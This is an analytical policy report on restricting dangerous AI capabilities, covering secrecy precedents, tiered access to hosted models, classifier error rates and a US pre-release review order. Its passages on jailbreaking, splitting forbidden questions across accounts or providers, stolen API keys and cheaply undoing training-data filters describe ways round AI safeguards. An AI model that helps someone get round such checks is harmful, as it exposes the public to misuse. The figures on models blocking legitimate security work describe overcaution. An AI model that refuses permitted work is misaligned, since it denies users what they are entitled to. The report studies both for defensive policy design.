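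A paper is harder to release in stages than a model, but someone can review it for dangerous details before publication. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to omit details from two studies of bird flu. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full within a few months. The Dutch government also required one researcher to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, which he applied for under protest and received.

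The bird flu reviewers knew which details worried them, but algorithms are harder to judge because their most important uses may emerge after publication. In 2017, Google researchers presented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, mainly as a better way to translate text, so a reviewer looking for danger would have had little reason to stop the paper.

AI companies already withhold papers for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Commercial secrecy can also slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it may hide findings about a product's weaknesses.

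### Nuclear secrets and the Progressive case

The legal analysis *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites a precedent from nuclear physics. Physicists began voluntarily withholding papers before the American government imposed secrecy. In 1940, Leo Szilard and others withheld several results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

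This is a strong example of secrecy causing a useful delay, but the conditions were unusual. Few laboratories could do the work, the physicists agreed on the danger, and building a bomb also required enormous factories. Many more people do AI research, and an algorithm that makes training cheaper reduces the size of the facility a rival needs.

Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials is "born secret", meaning that the law covers it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Other government information is normally classified only when an official decides to classify it.

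The main court test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help another country build a bomb sooner, and blocked publication.

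The order lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed its article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional, so the case is weak support for an AI secrecy law. It also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little when others can work out the same information.

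### The encryption precedent

The United States treated strong encryption as a munition for much of the Cold War and into the 1990s. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which wanted American intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign messages. Software companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys, while their American customers could use 128-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. A 128-bit key therefore has 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many values as a 40-bit key. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

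US export rules treated the same code differently in print and in electronic form. In 1994, the State Department told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could export a book of encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk. The following year, MIT Press published the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, as a book. PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, was under criminal investigation because the program had spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charges. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and turned it back into working software.

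Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department said he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued, arguing that the licensing requirement violated his freedom of speech. In 1996 a district court agreed that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional.

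The government transferred most encryption controls to the Commerce Department at the end of that year but kept the licensing requirement. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The panel said that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion without adequate court review. It expressed no view on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs.

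The Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Before they did, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products after a single technical review, and anyone could post public source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining rules, but a court dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce them against him.

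The old limits caused harm long after they ended. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak "export-grade" encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who intercepted a connection could force it to use this encryption. The attacks, named FREAK and Logjam, also worked against people in the United States. When researchers announced FREAK, more than a third of encrypted websites with trusted certificates still accepted the weak keys.

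Some of this history applies directly to AI algorithms, which can also be printed in a book. Model weights are much too large to print. At two bytes per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model takes up 6 trillion bytes, or about 2 billion pages of 3,000 characters each. But people can send weights over the internet as easily as they sent PGP, and rules that require weaker versions for foreigners could again leave insecure products in use for years.

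### What the First Amendment allows

Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, but they expect secrecy orders on research to face serious constitutional problems. An order that forbids publication in advance is a "classic prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher apply a test from one of the opinions in that case, which is whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

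The government would therefore need strong evidence that a particular AI paper would cause such damage before it could block publication. Mark and Scher argue that the case against *The Progressive* was easier to make because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of danger from AI than anything available when they wrote. But most algorithm papers don't enable an attack directly, since someone still has to train a model and use it. A paper that explained how to disable a widely used safeguard might come closer to meeting the test.

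On one view, weights have less First Amendment protection than algorithms. Researchers write algorithms partly to explain ideas to each other, and any trained programmer can read them. Weights are more like object code because they instruct a machine rather than a human reader. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected, so the government could argue from this comparison but could not cite the ruling as precedent. Opponents could reply that scientists publish weights so that others can study them, much as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle.

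If courts treat weights as speech, a licensing law might survive. Mark and Scher say it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A law aimed at the content of a model's output would also have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, such as preventing biological attacks, while a law that does not depend on content would face an easier test.

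The government might not have to prove that an attack was imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of a planned attack. That makes it easier to defend a licence for publishing dangerous weights than a ban on publishing a paper. Mark and Scher think either measure would require Congress to pass a new law, because existing agencies lack clear authority.

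### Delay and outside scrutiny

Secrecy is most useful when rivals cannot quickly repeat the work and someone uses the extra time to prepare. Delaying publication by six months might give a software company time to repair a flaw that an AI model has found. Delaying a new training algorithm for as long may achieve little if several companies are close to discovering it and nobody knows what defence to build.

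Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and training details, which helped Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. Without that openness, governments might have relied on data removal, believing it to be a much stronger safeguard than it is. Keeping the result secret would not have stopped a capable attacker from trying to undo the filter.

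As a compromise, Maiwald and colleagues published the method and results of their own study but withheld the models, the filtered and removed data, and the code for restoring the lost ability. Other scientists with enough computing power can repeat the work, but casual attackers don't get a ready-made tool.

Narrow restrictions seem a better default than secrecy for whole papers or fields. Governments could reserve compulsory restrictions for new data and specific details with a clear route to serious harm, and let independent experts see the withheld material. Each restriction could expire after six months unless officials showed that the information was still dangerous and not yet public.

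## Tiered access to hosted models

Structured access is the later name for what Brundage and colleagues called central access licensing, in which customers use a model remotely. Shevlane (2022) introduced the name in *Structured Access* and argued that the arrangement gives developers more control than withholding research does. Model weights are information, and on a suitable computer they are also a tool, so publishing them gives away both. Hosting the model lets people use the tool, within limits the developer sets, without giving them the information.

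Shevlane doubts that developers can get the same result by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online got the complete chatbot, including its offensive replies.

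Hosting allows two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may do what, and a developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls prevent customers from removing the use controls or building their own version without them. Keeping the weights on the owner's servers prevents most modification, although customers may still copy some of a model's abilities by distillation.

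OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of restricted access to a hosted model. Only approved users could use it, and developers needed permission to build applications on it. Tiered access goes further by giving users different capabilities depending on who they are and what they have demonstrated.

### From account to suspension

Suppose a bank hires a penetration tester to find weaknesses in its systems by attacking them. The tester asks a hosted model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. A criminal could send the same request, but the provider has several opportunities to tell the two users apart.

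Tiered access starts with the user account. Because users have to log in, the provider can connect each request to earlier ones, limit how many requests a customer sends, and set rules for logging in. An anonymous account does not identify the person sending the requests, so the provider also needs an identity check. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* show a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

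Checking a passport doesn't show what its owner plans to do, so providers also ask applicants to describe their work. Anyone can write a plausible description, so the supporting evidence matters more. A company's red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, has to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. It also has to supply professional certifications, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. This evidence shows that the applicant does legitimate security work, but not that every later request is part of it.

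Once the customer starts using the model, a classifier checks the requests and answers. The classifier can be a separate AI model that reads the text, or a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. A probe takes little extra computation because the main model has already done most of the calculation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines both types and needs one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests probes that look for cyber misuse in users' requests. Checking the answers as well is useful because a vague request can lead to a dangerous answer. The customer's tier determines what the classifier blocks, so the approved tester may get an exploit that the criminal is refused.

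The provider can log conversations and have people review those the classifier flags. A log can reveal a pattern, such as fifty ordinary questions that together amount to planning an attack. If reviewers find misuse, the provider can suspend the account or move it to a lower tier. A suspended customer still has the answers they already received.

### Answering only verified users

Some questions are hard to classify however good the classifier is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs to know this, and so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system. The model can consider the context of the conversation, but the user supplies that context and can make it up.

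Wybitul proposes that models refuse such questions by default and tell users which verification would unlock an answer. Experts would sort the knowledge in each field into categories. In the biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing require proof of identity, and an answer to the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. If the classifier is uncertain whether an answer belongs to a restricted category, the system could allow the answer but log it in more detail.

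The proposal is partly a defence against decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces and asks them one at a time. The usual rules let a model answer every piece, but Wybitul's would require a credential for some of them, which the attacker doesn't have. This only works if experts can identify pieces that are more useful for harm than for ordinary work, and Wybitul acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may not divide this way.

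Verification is easiest to justify for questions that the model would otherwise refuse, because it only adds an option for honest users. Requiring it for questions that models currently answer would burden those users more. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, but a few biologists would run into it all day while most people would never notice it. Commercial services check a user's identity for less than $2, but a biosafety certificate takes far more effort to get.

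The classifier could also be part of the model. Wybitul proposed a design in which developers would concentrate knowledge of virology in a separate module of the network, and software outside the model would check the user's authorisation whenever that module became active. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would also lose the knowledge stored there. The idea is appealing but was entirely theoretical when proposed.

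### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks honest people if malicious requests are rare. If a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
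| Answered | 1 | 989,901 |

The classifier blocks 10,098 requests, of which only 99, about 1%, are malicious. A stricter setting would catch the one malicious request it misses only by blocking even more legitimate ones. The provider also can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent, because if it suspended every flagged account, nearly all the suspended customers would be innocent.

Suppose security professionals send half of the wrongly blocked requests. If the provider verifies these people and stops blocking them, it wrongly blocks about 5,000 requests instead of 9,999. The classifier still catches the 99 malicious requests as long as no attacker gets verified.

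Suppose that one criminal, who sends 10 of the 100 malicious requests, fraudulently gets approved as a professional. All 10 now receive answers, and the classifier misses about one of the other 90, so the number of harmful answers rises from 1 to about 11. Verification gives honest professionals about 5,000 extra answers, and this one mistake gives a criminal about 10. Accepting the mistake is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does less than about 500 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That could be true for an explanation of how a piece of malware works, but it is surely false for help with attacking a power grid. Providers should therefore be much stricter about who gets the most dangerous capabilities.

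Real classifiers can do better than the one in the example. Wybitul cites an earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers that wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests. The 2026 system refuses only 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million. If 100 of every million requests were malicious and the system caught them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

Hacking is a harder case because attackers and ordinary programmers ask for much of the same code. Anthropic's publicly available models block most cyber work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the company is still trying to make them block fewer ordinary programming requests by mistake. Verification is therefore much more valuable for security work than in fields where classifiers rarely make mistakes.

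### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which at first limited its strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June, and that the model had by then found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The new members came from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

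When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it said that opening the model to everyone would require safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. It widened access through vetting instead. Its separate Cyber Verification Program already gave approved professionals versions of the Opus and Sonnet models with weaker safeguards. In October, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added the Mythos models to all of them.

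| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research on the most severe techniques |
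| What applicants must show | Identity, a description of their work, basic account security | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, tighter security | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier doesn't allow |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

For current models, Glasswing members move to the top tier without a new review. Anthropic reviews other applicants to that tier together with the US government. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. The programme leaves the safeguards on biology unchanged, so a verified penetration tester who asks about biological viruses gets the same treatment as anyone else.

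Anthropic retains participants' data by default to look for misuse, and people review the conversations that its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work.

The programme made Mythos available to many more people. In April, about 50 organisations could use it. Six months later, an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for Defense Access and expect a decision in about two days. Someone with Defense Access still can't use the model for everything a red team can, but the checks on individuals are light for a model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release.

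### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals much earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added higher tiers for people who could provide further evidence that they were defenders. Companies can apply for a whole team. On the form, they identify the organisation, explain how they plan to use the access and accept legal terms that supplement OpenAI's ordinary service contract.

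SecurityBrief reported that the programme would expand from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could access GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further for defensive work and that refused fewer security requests. By May, OpenAI was offering versions of the newer GPT-5.5 for tasks such as understanding unfamiliar code and reviewing fixes.

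OpenAI was admitting individuals to GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still adding organisations to Mythos in batches, although the two models were similarly capable. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which models attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the models' capabilities don't explain the difference in access.

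OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it might give vetted customers in the life sciences and biodefence a less restricted version after reviewing their intended use and their security.

OpenAI's logging rules exempt customers with zero data retention, whose conversations it doesn't store. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that these customers may face extra restrictions. This makes sense, since without logs OpenAI has to rely almost entirely on the checks it makes before granting access.

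### Google's Fairwind Program and the release of Argon

Google has limited some models to particular users and given those users early access to another. In July 2026, it offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners and did not publish its criteria for choosing them (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). In September, it launched the Fairwind Program, which provides a newer cyber model and CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes repairs. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program has more than 650 partners and that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority.

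Google checks the background of organisations that apply to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, including their security history. Partners may use the model for authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, and may give access only to their internal security teams. Each employee must log in individually, and the partner must track what employees do. This leaves some of the monitoring to the partner, which knows the employees best but may be reluctant to report them.

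Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, only briefly. On 30 September 2026, the company said it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Trusted cyber defenders received it first, and paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan were next in line (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that the model was available to everyone (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

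The defenders' head start lasted 13 days, less time than Anthropic aims to take to process one application for Red Team Access. Defenders with their tools ready could have scanned a lot of code in that time, but few large organisations can test and install many patches in two weeks. The delay may have been more useful to Google, which wanted to be sure the model was robust before expanding access (Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

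### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An attacker who can't pass the checks can try to take over the account of someone who has passed them. Many programs log in to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting API keys from these customers and will require logins that resist phishing, such as with a hardware key that won't work on a fake website.

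Customers might also resell their access. Anthropic requires separate approval for any service a customer builds on the less restricted models. A security firm can get approval for its own staff to use a model on a client's systems, but the client can't send the model instructions or see its raw output. The limits on the number of users also make resale harder. If an organisation in one of the upper tiers exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it removes the extra users.

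Defense Access has no such limit, and on Anthropic's Team plans it automatically covers every user in the organisation. One approval could cover many employees, most of whom Anthropic has not checked individually. Google's rule that only internal security teams may use its model seems safer. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule without making individual applicants do anything more.

Insiders are difficult to stop because they pass the identity check honestly and have a good reason to use the model. Background checks in the upper tiers may exclude some, and logs may help catch others. But customer checks don't cover everyone with access. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. A developer's suppliers and contractors need controls at least as strict as those for its customers.

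Anthropic and Google don't state on their programme pages how many applicants failed the checks or how many approved accounts they later suspended for misuse. Without these numbers, outsiders can't estimate how often fraudulent approvals happen, which mattered most in the example above. Companies could publish the totals without helping attackers. They could also hire testers to apply under false identities and report how many were approved, much as some retailers test whether their staff check customers' ages.

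### Getting past the classifier

Users can also try to get forbidden answers through an ordinary account by disguising their requests, which is called jailbreaking. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* but did not find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would produce detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the test.

This is good evidence that the system makes attacks slow and unreliable. But a real attacker may need the answer to only one question, and a method that failed on some of the eight questions could still have worked on others. The result also covers only one system at one time. Providers can update a classifier on a hosted model as soon as they learn of a new attack, but they will learn of it only if somebody reports it or it appears in the logs.

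Attackers can also divide a task between several accounts or several companies' models, so each provider sees only a few harmless-looking requests. A customer whom one company suspends can try another. Companies could share the names of people they have suspended for serious misuse, but an innocent person on such a list could lose access to every leading model. The list would need a high standard of evidence and a way to appeal.

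### Privacy

Security professionals who join these programmes accept closer monitoring in return for fewer blocked requests, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). This is a bigger sacrifice for them than for most users. A penetration tester's conversations may describe weaknesses that a bank or hospital hasn't repaired, which makes the provider's logs an attractive target for spies. The tester's client may also have forbidden any disclosure of the results.

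Anthropic plans to offer a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. For individuals, Wybitul worries more about surveillance, because the system connects a real name to every sensitive question. Wybitul recommends that providers use tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which studies how people use a model while protecting their privacy. Such tools can show that many users are asking about a technique, but they are less useful for finding the one customer who misuses it, so people will still have to read flagged conversations.

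A provider could reduce the risk by deleting unflagged conversations after a few weeks and keeping identity documents separate from the logs. It could still investigate a recent attack.

### Who gets left out

Large companies in rich countries are the easiest applicants to verify because they have certificates, annual reports and security departments. But many of the people who find or repair flaws in widely used software work alone or in small teams. Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access, which lets an independent researcher use the model to confirm that a flaw is real. An employee of an approved testing firm can also have the model develop a full exploit.

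Small firms without the usual accreditations can still apply for Red Team Access. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted document from their work. An established firm could assemble this in a few days, but a new firm has to wait until its registration is a year old. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

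Foreign defenders have less control over whether they are approved. According to an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that someone will divert the capabilities or that a government will force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they count against a hospital's security team in an authoritarian country, however honest its members are. Approval doesn't guarantee continued access either. The June 2026 export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

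The companies reply that access is expanding. Anthropic says it wants to give as many defenders access as it responsibly can and is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad. Google Cloud is offering Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber (Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*). This expansion mostly benefits large institutions, though. For people without a certificate or a well-known employer, Wybitul suggests manual approval and cooperation with regional authorities, which would be slower but fairer than an automatic refusal.

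### What defenders have done with the head start

The main argument for giving defenders early access is that they can repair flaws before attackers get models of similar strength. Glasswing provides some evidence on whether this happens. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck examined the record Anthropic publishes of flaws it has found and reported to software maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

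The 217 fixes are probably an undercount, because maintainers can repair a flaw without anyone updating the record. The record may also leave out much of what Glasswing's members did with their own software. *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report, puts the project's total at more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, many of which companies may have repaired privately. Even so, the gap between 12,000 new findings and 15 recorded fixes is too large for slow record-keeping alone to explain.

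The delay starts before a maintainer hears about a flaw. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of scanning. Its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. The company now offers free scans directly to open-source projects as well. VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to work out which reports are correct. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure may not apply to reports nobody has reviewed, and a real bug doesn't always create a security risk.

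Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced a long-term programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure and proposes repairs for open-source software. It had already set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software or automate part of that work, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits pay for more scans and AI-written repairs, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to check each repair before accepting it. Paying maintainers for that time would probably improve security more than many more reports would.

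## Government review before release under unpublished rules

The developers described above choose their own tiers and customers. Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced who gets the strongest American models first, under Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Under it, the government asks developers to show it certain models before release. The test for choosing those models is secret, and the White House has not published the procedure.

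### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, among other tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

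The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether their model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The early access is meant to help defend critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

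Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces this clause to a dispute over an earlier draft, which gave the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The objectors worried, among other things, that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Trump signed the 30-day version 12 days after the cancellation.

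Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already completed more than 40 assessments of AI models under publicly announced agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The order gave the decisive judgement to an intelligence agency instead of this civilian office. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order.

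### One model's route through the review

Suppose a company finishes a hosted model on 1 March. It asks the government whether the model is covered, and officials run the benchmark. If the model is above the threshold, officials can spend the rest of March looking for ways an attacker could use it and agreeing with the company on a list of partners. On 31 March the partners receive the model and start searching their own software for flaws. The order creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the searches and the distribution of repairs. If the partners get a two-week head start, the public release comes on 14 April, about six weeks after the company finished the model.

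The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, though many summaries describe it as the wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's 30 days.

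The company can decline to share the model, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that it can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Before release, declining to share may have nearly the same effect as opting out, because a hosted model is on the company's servers and the NSA needs some way to run it. After release, the agency can test the public version without the company's consent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the review could miss a danger. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The criteria in the order concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology would not meet them.

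### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The first practical case came before the framework was ready. In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 widely at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

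OpenAI launched the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June for about 20 organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI describes a more limited government role in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it limited the preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part.

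Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman said federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. He said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part. They approved a broad release, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

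OpenAI's tests had placed Sol below the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety policy. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not combine them into a complete working exploit by itself. Outsiders cannot tell how it compared with the government's standard, because the benchmark was not due until August. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in comments to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

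Thirteen days is a short delay, and the exchange with CAISI may have improved the model's safeguards. But the order provides only for a joint choice of early partners, and with Sol, officials also decided when everyone else got the model. OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders.

### A finished framework behind closed doors

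On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark secret, not the framework, but the official said the administration would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people briefed on such meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the main points:

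- A covered frontier model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
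- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption leaves out the models for which an early check could do the most good, because nobody can recall published weights. It is easier to defend if the alternative would burden American developers of open models but not their Chinese competitors. Still, an American company could publish the weights of a model as capable as Sol without any review under this framework.

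Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. Reviewing models at that stage makes sense for studying what customers will get, but it doesn't address accidents during development and testing, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through the review before its release in early September. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary but that "we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" cyber level. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying customers were to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

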